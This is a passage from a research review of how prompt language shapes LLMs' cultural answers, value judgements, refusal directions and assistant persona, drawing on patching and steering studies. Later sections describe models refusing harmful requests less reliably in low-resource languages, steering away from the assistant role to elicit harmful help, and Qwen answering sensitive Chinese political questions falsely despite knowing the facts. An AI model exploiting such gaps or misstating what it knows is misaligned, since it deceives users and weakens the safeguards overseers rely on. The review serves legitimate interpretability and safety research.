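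For a user who writes only in Chinese, the Chinese answer matters whatever its cause. But a disposition that depends on the language still has to be stable within that language. On the Political Compass, GPT-3.5's shift to the right in French was stable, appearing under all three versions. Its shift in Spanish wasn't stable, and it was also absent when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a different political test. They argue that such scores belong to a combination of model, language and questionnaire, and aren't evidence that a model holds different political beliefs in different languages.

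## Where cultural defaults and value preferences are set inside the model

Patching tests could distinguish between the three accounts, but the closest experiments so far concern cultural facts, such as which first names are common in a country. Other studies push a model towards a value in several languages, or train it in one language and test it in others.

### Knowing a fact about a culture without using it

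Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese speakers learning English often say that pumpkins are green even though they know American ones are orange. Veselovsky and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o. When they asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". The model contained the Japanese fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

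To measure this, they wrote questions with one American answer and one local answer, and tested seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They compared two ways of asking:

gap = local answers when an English question starts with "I live in [country]" − local answers when the question is in the local language and names no country

The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It was 35 points in Gemma-2-9B but 22 in the larger Gemma-2-27B, and the larger of two Llama models also had a smaller gap. The widest gap was 68 points, for Aya-8B in Bengali. Part of that gap may come from the model's weak Bengali, since the questions that named a country were in English.

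Adding a single word such as "baguette" or "ruble" to the question closed much of the gap, so the prompt language seems to be a weaker cue than the name of a local food or currency.

About 60% of the 11,974 test items ask which name or city is most likely to be the user's. The others are mostly about food, customs and laws, and few ask what is right or wrong. The user's language is also more relevant in this test than in a moral dilemma, because it helps a model guess the user's name.

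### The layers where the local answer appears

Veselovsky and colleagues then used activation patching to find where Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, settles on a local answer. One English prompt offers two common names, (1) George and (2) Sergey, and the model picks George. The Russian translation labels the same names A and B, and there the model picks Sergey. The researchers copied the state at the last position of the Russian prompt into the English prompt, one layer at a time. There were three possible answers:

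- "1" meant that the English default had survived.
- "B" meant that the copied state already contained the finished Russian answer.
- "2" meant that the model had switched to the Russian name but still used the labels of the English prompt.

Copying states into early layers left the English default in place, and copying them into late layers mostly produced "B". Copying them into the layers in between made "2" more likely, with a rise at layer 23 and a drop at layer 30. The researchers also copied states from translated prompts that named the user's country into translated prompts that didn't. This had a stronger effect at the same layers.

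The prompts use different labels, so the patch didn't simply transfer a letter. But the Russian prompt is otherwise a plain translation, so its options seem to be in the same order, and the copied state might represent "the second option" rather than "the Russian name". Reversing the order in one of the prompts would show which it represents.

Copying the Russian state into the English run at layer 23 changed the answer, whereas the late-output account predicts no change. The model still had 19 layers to run, and it expressed the new choice in the English prompt's labels. For these items, at least, the prompt language affects which answer the model selects before the final stage of wording. The last position is only where the choice becomes usable for the reply. The model may have inferred earlier, at the words of the question, that the user was probably Russian.

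A second study found a similar range of layers by reading states instead of changing them. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, used everyday questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids?", with options typical of different countries. They asked them in eight languages and applied the logit lens at each layer to see which country's answer was ahead. Answers typical of the country associated with the prompt language, such as Mexico for Spanish, became much more common in the later layers:

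| Model | Evidence | Layers | Share of the model's depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Patching | 23–30 of 42 | 55–71% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Logit lens | 30–35 of 46 | 65–76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Logit lens | 22–25 of 32 | 69–78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logit lens | 30–31 of 36 | 83–86% |

A general drift towards one country's answers could have produced the same rise, so the researchers measured how quickly each country's share grew in each prompt language. In Llama, every country's share except Algeria's grew fastest when the prompt was in that country's language. The other two models had more exceptions, often because American answers became more common in several languages.

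The logit lens results look somewhat more favourable to the late-output account, but they probably place the choice too late. Agreement between languages jumped at the same layers, which suggests that the lens couldn't detect a stable answer any earlier. The lens shows when the choice turns into an answer letter, and the model may have made the choice before that.

### Steering towards a culture

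If the model has an internal direction for "answer as someone from Turkey would", adding it should have the same effect as naming the country. Veselovsky and colleagues built such directions from the average difference between prompts with and without a sentence like "I live in Turkey". Adding them to Gemma-2-9B made its answers more local from around layer 19 to about layer 28.

The vectors carried over between languages and tasks. The table gives the share of local answers, with one vector made from English prompts on all four tests and another made only from translated questions about names:

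| Test | Language only | English vector | Names vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60.7% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| Cities | 42.6% | 68.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| AI-written cultural questions | 55.7% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

The names vector helped with cities almost as much as the English vector did, so it must contain more than information about names. The two vectors' gains were smallest, at 1.7 to 3.2 points, on CulturalBench, an existing test with some questions closer to values, such as which style of festival best expresses a collective identity.

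The researchers also averaged the vectors for all cultures except one and applied the result to prompts in the excluded culture's language. With two options, such a vector might only steer the model away from the American answer, so they repeated the test with five options from five cultures. In Russian, the share of Russian answers rose from 28.6% to 56.5%, about as much as with the vector made for Russia. In French, the share of French answers rose only from 23.3% to 29.2%. The language-as-cue account would predict the Russian result, because the vector seems to make the model answer for the user's own culture, while the prompt language indicates which culture that is. Veselovsky and colleagues regard this evidence as preliminary.

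Language alone had a weaker effect. A vector made by subtracting English prompts from their translations, with no country named in either, raised the share of local answers by about 7 percentage points on average. In Russian, it raised the share from 53.2% to 61.4%, while a vector made by stating the country raised it to 79.3%.

These directions are also imprecise. When asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Turkish vector gave the dabke, which it correctly placed in the Levant. With the Bangladesh vector, it gave a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India.

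### Value vectors from Chinese and English

*Same Values, Different Languages?* uses a set of dilemmas called *C-Voices*, based on the twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party promotes as "core socialist values", including harmony, freedom, the rule of law, patriotism and integrity. The researchers took topics from the newspaper People's Daily and had a DeepSeek model write dilemmas about them in Chinese, each with one action that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Two reviewers removed weak items, leaving 14,400, which the team translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

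Four models rated how closely the value-upholding action matched what they would do, from 0 to 4. The average scores, apparently rescaled to 100, were:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.02 | 93.69 | 90.18 | 89.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.03 | 88.97 | 91.78 | 87.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.53 | 88.52 | 87.02 | 81.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.55 | 88.06 | 79.55 | 91.36 |

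None of the four models scored highest in Chinese, although they should have if Chinese prompts evoked Chinese values. Mistral scored almost 25 points lower in Chinese than in English.

In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county can build resorts that would help the economy but harm wildlife. Building them counts as upholding freedom because the county chooses its own path. Mistral rated this action 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its Chinese explanation put wildlife first, while the Russian one emphasised free decisions and economic growth.

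Some of the gaps may come from the rating scale. In the published Japanese prompt, the labels for 2 and 3 both include the phrase for "somewhat similar", while the Chinese labels are clearly distinct. Mistral may also simply be worse at Chinese, because its training text was mainly English.

The researchers then looked for each value inside the models. They averaged the states for options that uphold the value (μ⁺) and for options that sacrifice it (μ⁻), and scaled the difference to a length of 1:

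v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|

If the averages are (5, 3) and (5, −1), the difference is (0, 4), and dividing by its length of 4 gives v = (0, 1). The first number, which might stand for the topic, cancels out. On new dilemmas, directions computed this way identified the option that upheld the value with 84% accuracy on average.

To steer a model, they added v at the half of its layers where the two averages were furthest apart, and only when the state already pointed slightly in v's direction. Mistral's score in Chinese rose from 63.55 to 83.40, and the gap with its English score shrank to about 8 points. Adding v at every layer of Qwen3-8B lowered the score.

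Vectors made from the Chinese dilemmas also raised scores in five other languages, which counts against a strong version of the separate-values account. This result is useful because most earlier transfer experiments started from English.

However, the vectors may represent a general difference between decent and selfish behaviour rather than anything distinctively Chinese. The options that sacrifice a value include nepotism, abuse of power and lazy government, which people in most countries would condemn. The value-upholding action is also always option A, so a vector that made a model more agreeable, or more likely to choose A, would raise the scores. In a separate test, steering made free-form Chinese answers less harmful, which suggests that the vectors do more than make a model choose A.

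Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, avoided some of these problems. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, power and tradition, and made two English vectors for each. The intrinsic vector is the difference between ordinary replies that express the value and replies that don't. The prompted vector is the same difference when the model is given an instruction such as "You value Stimulation".

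They added these vectors to Qwen2.5-7B while it answered Schwartz's own questionnaire, which has a six-point scale. These are the average increases in the score for the target value:

| English vector | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 |
| Intrinsic, without the part shared with prompted | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.28 | −0.58 |
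| Prompted, without the part shared with intrinsic | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.96 |

The grammar directions that Boguraev and colleagues studied worked better between similar languages. The same may be true of values, since English vectors had more effect in Spanish and French than in Chinese and Korean in the first two rows. But when the model answered in its own words, the intrinsic vectors raised scores by 0.85 to 1.06 points out of 10 in all five languages, so the pattern may depend on the answer format.

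For the last two rows, the researchers removed from each vector whatever pointed along the other:

remaining intrinsic = intrinsic − (intrinsic · prompted / prompted · prompted) · prompted

For example, if the intrinsic vector is (2, 2) and the prompted one is (4, 0), the fraction is 8/16, so the remainder is (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2). Removing the shared part took away most of the intrinsic vectors' effect, so that part seems to carry much of the value's meaning. The ten shared directions also form roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with benevolence close to universalism and far from achievement. The prompted vectors kept more of their effect, perhaps because they also make the model follow instructions more closely in general.

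Steering worked best in the middle layers. Together with the results from the Chinese vectors, this is good evidence that models can use some of the same value directions in several languages. Both the late-output and language-as-cue accounts predict such transfer, so the evidence doesn't favor either one. The accounts differ on where the English and Chinese versions of a dilemma lie along a value direction before steering. Neither study reports these positions, although doing so would take only one extra measurement.

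### Training in one language and testing in others

Steering is temporary, but training changes a model's parameters. If a model's opinions are separate in each language, training it on English opinions should not change its German ones. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) tested this. The study also found almost no overall differences between answers in five European languages, and the training was meant to show whether that similarity was a coincidence.

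The training data were 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. Direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one, produced a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of both Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Agreement was the preferred answer as often as disagreement, so a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

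Opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages. The right-wing training had more effect, since both models started left of centre. The languages differed significantly only in the right-leaning Llama, on the welfare state. When the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of choosing an answer, the right-leaning versions were also less left-wing than the originals, though most still leaned left.

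The result is hard to reconcile with separate political values for each language, at least in these two models and five languages. But the languages are closely related and all have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), where training in languages such as Farsi and Korean changed cultural values by different amounts in different test languages. They also say that their experiment doesn't show how the opinions transfer. The training might have changed a shared judgement in the middle layers, or a later step that turns judgements into agreement in any language.

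Resck and colleagues tried to train models not to change their answers with the language of the question when the answer should stay the same. For example, a model told that the user is British may still name Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Their method, C-3PO, asks a model each question in eight languages and treats the most common answer as correct if it appears in at least two languages and there is no tie. It then uses direct preference optimisation to make that answer more likely in every language. No one has to decide which culture's answer is right, and English has no special role.

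They measured agreement between languages with a version of Fleiss's kappa that counts an invalid reply as a disagreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two languages agree on 55% of questions and chance would give 25%, the score is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40. The results on new questions were:

| Model | Original | Original, told a nationality | After C-3PO |
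|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.405 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.484 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.658 |

Telling a model which nationality to adopt helped little. Naming the country did remove most of the difference between languages in Jeripity Venkata's study, but that study compared average scores for advice, which can match even when many individual answers differ.

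A model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language would get a perfect consistency score, even though the answer is wrong for that user. Resck and colleagues therefore also measured how often answers matched the stated nationality. The match rate changed little in Qwen and Gemma but fell from 49.9% to 43.1% in Llama. Llama also lost 7.8 points on a test of knowledge about the countries in the training data. A version that gave more weight to confident answers recovered most of both losses.

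They explain this by saying that Llama's answers depended most on the prompt language to begin with, so the training had more to override. This is plausible but untested. They also leave open whether such light training changes the internal states where the inconsistency arises or only the behaviour that follows from them. The improvement shows that developers can reduce the prompt language's influence on answers about everyday facts, but not where in the model that influence begins.

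### Whether a steering vector recreates a natural state

A steering vector can change an answer without recreating anything that normally happens in the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, started with a case where an edit clearly does change what the model works from. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current position after each one. Then they edited part of the model's internal representation of the position without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

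They next tested ordinary steering on two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt had ten examples. In the shuffled prompts, the answers belonged to the wrong examples, so the model couldn't tell what the task was. The researchers tried to restore the right answer by editing one layer, and compared the effect with that of copying in the states from a correct prompt at that layer and all later ones:

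effect = gain from the edit / gain from copying the correct states at all remaining layers

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well, including one made for a different task. Steering worked without reproducing what the model does when it understands the task. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well and tested one task per model, so their result shows that steering can work this way but not how often it does.

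Two of the studies of culture and values made much smaller edits. Veselovsky and colleagues added at most twice the average difference between their paired prompts. The average of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length, so the edit was at most about twice the natural difference between two paired prompts. Han and colleagues added four times the average difference, at every token. The *C-Voices* vectors have a length of 1 in each layer, which could be large or small compared with the natural difference. On size alone, the objection is weaker for the first two studies than for the tasks that Shih and colleagues tested.

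Veselovsky and colleagues also ran a patching experiment, in which they copied a natural state at a single layer and the model's answer changed. The same kind of copy did almost nothing in Shih and colleagues' two tasks. The patching result is therefore the strongest evidence here that a prompt's language changes something the model uses, though mostly for names, cities and cultural facts.

Neither of the two studies of value vectors includes an equivalent test. Their vectors might favour certain words without changing how the model judges a case. Han and colleagues found signs of this in the prompted vectors, which raise the probability of obvious value words, such as "success" for achievement. The part of these vectors that the intrinsic ones lack raises the probability of such words even more, and in several languages. A vector like that could raise questionnaire scores in Korean without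 changing how the model judges real dilemmas in that language.

Follow-up questions could help to show whether an edit changed a judgement the model uses or only made words of blame more likely. Suppose researchers edit a model's state so that it condemns the parents who demanded a paternity test. If the model uses the edited judgement, it should also say that the parents owe the girlfriend an apology, and should not start blaming the girlfriend when the next question is about her. A vector that only favours words of blame would probably make the model criticise whoever the question mentions.

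### The missing experiment on values

A short search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that patches middle-layer states between languages on value questions. Li and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas examined only written output. Resck and colleagues recommend causal patching as a next step for cultural inconsistency.

Much of the material for such a study already exists. Mistral rated the plan for the mountain resorts 0 in Chinese and 4 in Russian. Researchers could first check that Mistral can correctly answer questions about the Chinese version, such as what the environmental groups want. They could then copy the internal state from the Russian run into the Chinese run, one layer at a time, with the rating scale reversed in the Chinese prompt so that 0 means "very much like my choice". Before patching, Mistral would still have to clearly reject the plan in Chinese, which would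 now mean a rating of 4. If the patch then changed the rating to 0, it would have carried over approval of the plan rather than just the number 4.

They would also need a control that patches in a state from a different Russian dilemma that Mistral rated 4. If that state worked just as well, the patch would be transferring a general tendency to approve, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model judged this plan.

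## Refusal and the assistant persona across languages

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help committing fraud. They usually want a model to refuse the same requests in every language, which makes refusal easier to compare across languages than a verdict on a family dispute. Researchers have compared the internal states behind refusal across languages, as well as those behind the assistant persona, the helpful character a chatbot plays unless someone asks it to play another.

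### Two directions made from averages

Both kinds of research use the difference of averages familiar from steering. For refusal, researchers record the model's state at the end of many harmful and harmless requests:

refusal direction = average state after harmful requests − average state after harmless requests

For the persona, they compare ordinary answers with answers in which the model plays a role, such as a pirate or a prophet:

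assistant direction = average state in ordinary answers − average state in role-play

Lu et al. (2026) introduced the second direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, and studied it only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extended the study to 31 languages.

If both averages come from the same language, the subtraction removes most of the information about which language it is. Suppose a state has two numbers, the first representing language and the second the tendency to refuse. In English, harmful requests average (1, 4) and harmless ones (1, 0), so the refusal direction is (0, 4). In another language, the averages are (3, 1) and (3, 0), so the refusal direction is (0, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of 1, but the second is a quarter as long. If the model refuses whenever the second number is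 above 2, it will refuse the harmful requests in English and answer them in the other language.

Cosine similarity ignores this difference in length. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that includes it:

retained share = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

Yoo and colleagues report that Oppong and colleagues found that the English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages.

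### Refusal in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They computed a refusal direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, using internal states at the end of the prompt. The directions were nearly parallel across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were most similar at around layer 12 of 32.

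The directions also affected behaviour in other languages. The researchers added the English, German or Thai direction to the states of three models as they processed harmful requests. With the English direction, Gemma 2 9B refused every request in all the languages except Yoruba, where the share it refused rose from 42% to 72%. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal directions are universal among languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

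This is good evidence of a shared mechanism for refusing, but not necessarily of a shared judgement about harm. Wang and colleagues note that a model must recognise a request as harmful before it refuses, and that other research has found different internal representations for these two steps. Their direction represents refusal, so a model could use the same mechanism to refuse in Thai and English and still recognise harm less reliably in Thai.

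The researchers did find that harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart inside the models when they weren't in English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a state's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

score = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama it was 0.50 in English, but 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. The differences were smaller in Gemma, where English scored 0.31 and the other languages compared scored 0.23 to 0.29.

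Wang and colleagues see this weaker separation as a key reason models refuse less reliably outside English. But Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though the model refused far less often in Yoruba. The score also depends on the whole state, so two groups can be far apart for reasons unrelated to refusal.

The researchers recorded these states before the models had written anything, so the weaker separation is evidence against the late-output account, at least for refusal. One language's direction also works in another, which is evidence against fully separate mechanisms. The results fit a shared mechanism that receives a different input in each language. The input may differ because the model understands the request less well in some languages, not because it treats the language as a cue about what is acceptable.

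### Languages with less training text

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) also tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model refused about three quarters of harmful requests in Belarusian but few in the other two languages. With the English refusal direction added, it refused 99% in Belarusian, 59% in Bashkir and 57% in Tajik.

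Ivanova also computed a direction from each language and tested how strongly an intervention along it affected refusals in every language. Because the model refused so rarely in Bashkir and Tajik, there was little room for change in this test, so she divided by the largest change possible:

effect = change in the refusal rate / largest possible change

An effect of 1 means that the intervention changed refusals as much as it could, and a negative effect means that they changed in the opposite direction. These are the effects she reports or that follow from her published rates:

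| Direction from | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Transfer was asymmetric. The English direction had a strong effect in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction had almost none in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction produced 63% of the possible change in Belarusian. The scores for Bashkir and Tajik as test languages are also uncertain. The largest possible changes in those languages were only 12 and 8 percentage points, so a small change in the refusal rate changes the score a lot.

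Geometric similarity did not predict these effects well. The English direction worked well in Bashkir even though the English and Bashkir directions were almost perpendicular at layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction (cosine similarity of about −0.01). When she compared other layers, the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. A comparison at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that the model represents earlier or later in another language.

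Steering directions made in different languages can be very similar and still have small effects. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, compared directions made in five languages. Of its three models, Ministral had the most similar directions (0.90 on average) and the smallest effects, partly because the researchers could steer it only gently. In Llama, a direction from another language had about half the effect of one from the test language, while in Qwen it had the full effect.

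Ivanova tested only one model, and nobody with native proficiency checked the machine translations. She reviewed them herself using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which she considers least adequate for checking the Bashkir. Some of the weak Bashkir results may therefore come from requests that were no longer clearly harmful after translation.

### The assistant direction in 31 languages

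Yoo and colleagues studied the assistant persona mainly in Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that supports more than 100 languages. They used 30 roles, such as angel, prisoner and teacher, and 50 questions, such as how to maintain friendships. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the roles and questions from English. Qwen answered the questions normally and in each role, and another model rated how fully it had played the role. The researchers kept only the full role-plays, averaged Qwen's states over the words of each reply, and computed an assistant direction for each language.

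They compared these directions at layer 32, halfway through the model:

| Compared with the English direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A second English run | 0.969 |
| Spanish, the most similar | 0.911 |
| Average of 11 high-resource languages | 0.846 |
| Average of 10 medium-resource languages | 0.777 |
| Average of 9 low-resource languages | 0.577 |
| Swahili, the least similar | 0.378 |

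The average for all 30 languages was 0.743. Random variation between runs can't explain such a low figure for Swahili, since two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the random errors in the runs are independent, we can estimate what the similarity would be without them:

0.378 / √(0.969 · 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The directions still have a lot in common. In 26 of the 31 languages, the Jacobian lens associated the direction most closely with the word "recommendations" or "policies", so in most languages the direction seems to represent something like giving advice.

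Yoo and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, to estimate how much training text Qwen had in that language. Languages with a larger share had directions closer to the English one (a correlation of 0.77). Their directions were also longer (0.90), which means that ordinary answers and role-play were further apart. The correlation between a language's share and its direction's similarity to the English one was 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. Similarity between a language's basic vocabulary and English vocabulary didn't explain the pattern in Qwen.

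They also measured where ordinary answers in each language lie along the English assistant direction. Answers in low-resource languages were closer to the role-playing end. This affects activation capping, a safety method that sets a minimum position along the direction and raises any lower state to it. If the minimum were based on English, capping would leave the average ordinary answer in English unchanged but alter the average in all 30 other languages.

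Yoo and colleagues suggest that in low-resource languages the model starts closer to leaving its assistant role. But their measure of the model's position along the assistant direction doesn't subtract role-playing states in the same language, whereas the direction itself does. If ordinary answers scored 10 and role-play 4 in English, and both scored 5 lower in Swahili, ordinary Swahili answers (5) would look almost like English role-play (4), even though the two kinds of answer are 6 apart in both languages.

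A comparison within each language somewhat supports their interpretation. The states in which Qwen gave harmful help were closer to its ordinary state in low-resource languages (a distance of 5.7% of a state's typical length) than in high-resource ones (8.0%). However, the comparison covers only eight languages, and the margins of error overlap slightly.

### What else could make the directions differ

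No native speakers checked the translations. If the instruction to play a prophet or a prisoner sounds odd in Burmese, the model may play the role differently, which would change the direction even if its assistant persona were the same.

Qwen also fully played the role less often in languages with fewer resources, doing so in 82% of replies in high-resource languages, 68% in medium-resource ones and 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all the replies, and the correlations hardly changed. This gives every language the same number of replies, but it doesn't correct for weaker role-play. If an ordinary answer is at 10 along some axis and full role-play is at 4, partial role-play might be at 7, which would halve the difference without any change in the assistant persona. The rating model may also recognise good role-play less reliably in some languages.

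The model's internal states during ordinary answers, which involve no acting, also became less similar to those for English answers as the amount of training text decreased. But these states contain information about the language itself, so we would expect them to differ even if the persona doesn't.

Part of the effect may come from how the tokenizer divides words. Low-resource languages need more tokens for the same text, and languages with more tokens per character had directions less similar to the English one. When the researchers accounted for both tokenization and the amount of web text, each still predicted similarity.

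The size of the differences depends on the method. When Yoo and colleagues computed persona directions another way, using just five contrasting roles, the average similarity to English rose from 0.58 to 0.71 in low-resource languages and from 0.85 to 0.92 in high-resource ones. The order of the three groups stayed the same. Gemma and Llama showed similar trends, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to Qwen, although the researchers did most of the detailed tests, including the steering, only in Qwen.

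### Why the difference probably doesn't arise at the end

In Qwen3-32B, the assistant directions for different languages already differ at layer 32 of 64, with half of the computation for each word still to come. This counts against the idea that the persona is identical in every language until the model puts its answer into words.

The pattern across layers also suggests that the final wording did not cause the difference. Similarity to English rose through the middle layers, and the gap between high- and low-resource languages narrowed towards the last layers, where we would expect it to widen if the wording were the cause.

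Yoo and colleagues averaged the states over whole replies, so a difference that first arose in the final layers could also appear in the middle layers. For example, if the final layers produce more formal wording in Swahili at the start of a reply, that wording can affect the states of later words at layer 32. Computing the assistant direction at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the reply, would avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues computed their refusal directions this way.

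Even a difference that clearly begins early could have several causes. Qwen may have learned different ideas of an assistant from texts in different languages, or its developers may have given it less assistant training in some languages. Yoo and colleagues could not test these explanations because they had no access to the training data.

### Moving a persona from one language to another

The English and local assistant directions had similar effects on behaviour, although they point at different angles. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages on a test designed to draw it out of its assistant role. Steering strongly towards the assistant end reduced the share of replies that clearly gave harmful help from 51% to 23%. The local direction usually had a slightly larger effect than the English one. The difference averaged 2.1 percentage points when they steered away from the assistant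 end. When they steered towards it, the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

A push along the English direction also moves the state along the local direction, in proportion to the cosine similarity of the two directions. If the similarity is 0.6, a push of length 10 moves the state by 6 along the local direction. If only the local direction mattered, English steering should be much weaker in languages with low similarity. The small average difference suggests that the part the directions share causes most of the effect, although strong steering can also change behaviour without recreating a state that occurs naturally.

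Like refusal directions, persona vectors seem to transfer unequally between languages. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*, studied vectors that give a model an "evil" persona. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, these vectors transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse, possibly because a vector is less noisy when it comes from a language the model knows well. The same may be true of the English topic vectors of Schut and colleagues.

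Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, transferred personality traits by changing a model's parameters instead of its internal states. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on English dialogues to be high or low in each of five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the original parameters from those of a trained copy gives a personality vector. They then combined the vectors with a Korean version of the same Llama model:

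new model = Llama + 0.6 · (Korean model − Llama) + 1.4 · (personality copy − Llama)

They interviewed the result with the Korean version of a personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored its answers from 1 to 5. They also tested the vectors in a Chinese version of Llama. These are the scores for extraversion:

| Model | With low-extraversion training or vector | Original | With high-extraversion training or vector |
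|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained directly | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Korean model | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 |
| Chinese model | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score by 1.29 points in the Korean model and 1.50 in the Chinese one, compared with 1.68 when Llama received the training. The low-extraversion vector lowered it by only 0.15 and 0.12 points, compared with 0.85 in Llama. English training can therefore make a Korean model more extraverted, but it was much less effective at reducing extraversion.

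Sun and colleagues argue that the vectors encode personality rather than English wording. The result makes a purely English effect unlikely. But the combined model keeps only 60% of the changes that adapted Llama to Korean, so it has partly reverted to the original model. The vectors also change parameters throughout the network, so the experiment doesn't show at which layer the languages share a personality.

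### Why Chinese is an exception

Among the languages Yoo and colleagues studied, Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text, but Qwen's Chinese assistant direction had a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its similarity to the remaining 29 directions averaged 0.51, compared with 0.79 among those 29.

The Chinese direction was also the longest, at 28.3, compared with 23.2 for English. This means that ordinary answers and role-play are further apart in Chinese than in any other language tested, but they differ along a different direction. So the problem in Chinese isn't a weak distinction between the two, as it may be in Swahili.

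Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant persona includes a stronger element of following rules. Their evidence from the Jacobian lens is weak, because the words most associated with the assistant end of the Chinese direction include unrelated sexual terms as well as "adherence". In addition, Qwen's developers probably used more Chinese text than web statistics suggest, and they may have trained its assistant behaviour differently in Chinese.

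Yoo and colleagues suggest that this rule-following may come from political subjects that Qwen avoids or answers falsely. They say this happens in Chinese, citing *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). However, the example questions published in that study are in English. The study is good evidence that Qwen withholds knowledge, but it doesn't show that Chinese prompts make it do so.

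### Withholding what a model knows

Casademunt and colleagues wrote questions about 12 subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, and selected 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer badly. Only 6% of its replies were refusals, but 37% contained at least one claim that contradicted the reference facts.

Ignorance can't explain most of these errors, because Qwen evidently has much of the knowledge that its answers leave out or contradict. For 69% of the reference facts, its ten replies to the question stated the fact correctly more often than they contradicted it. When asked to judge its own replies as though another model had written them, it distinguished truthful from untruthful ones with 86% accuracy, with both kinds counted equally. GPT-4.1 Mini, which had supplied the reference facts, reached 92%.

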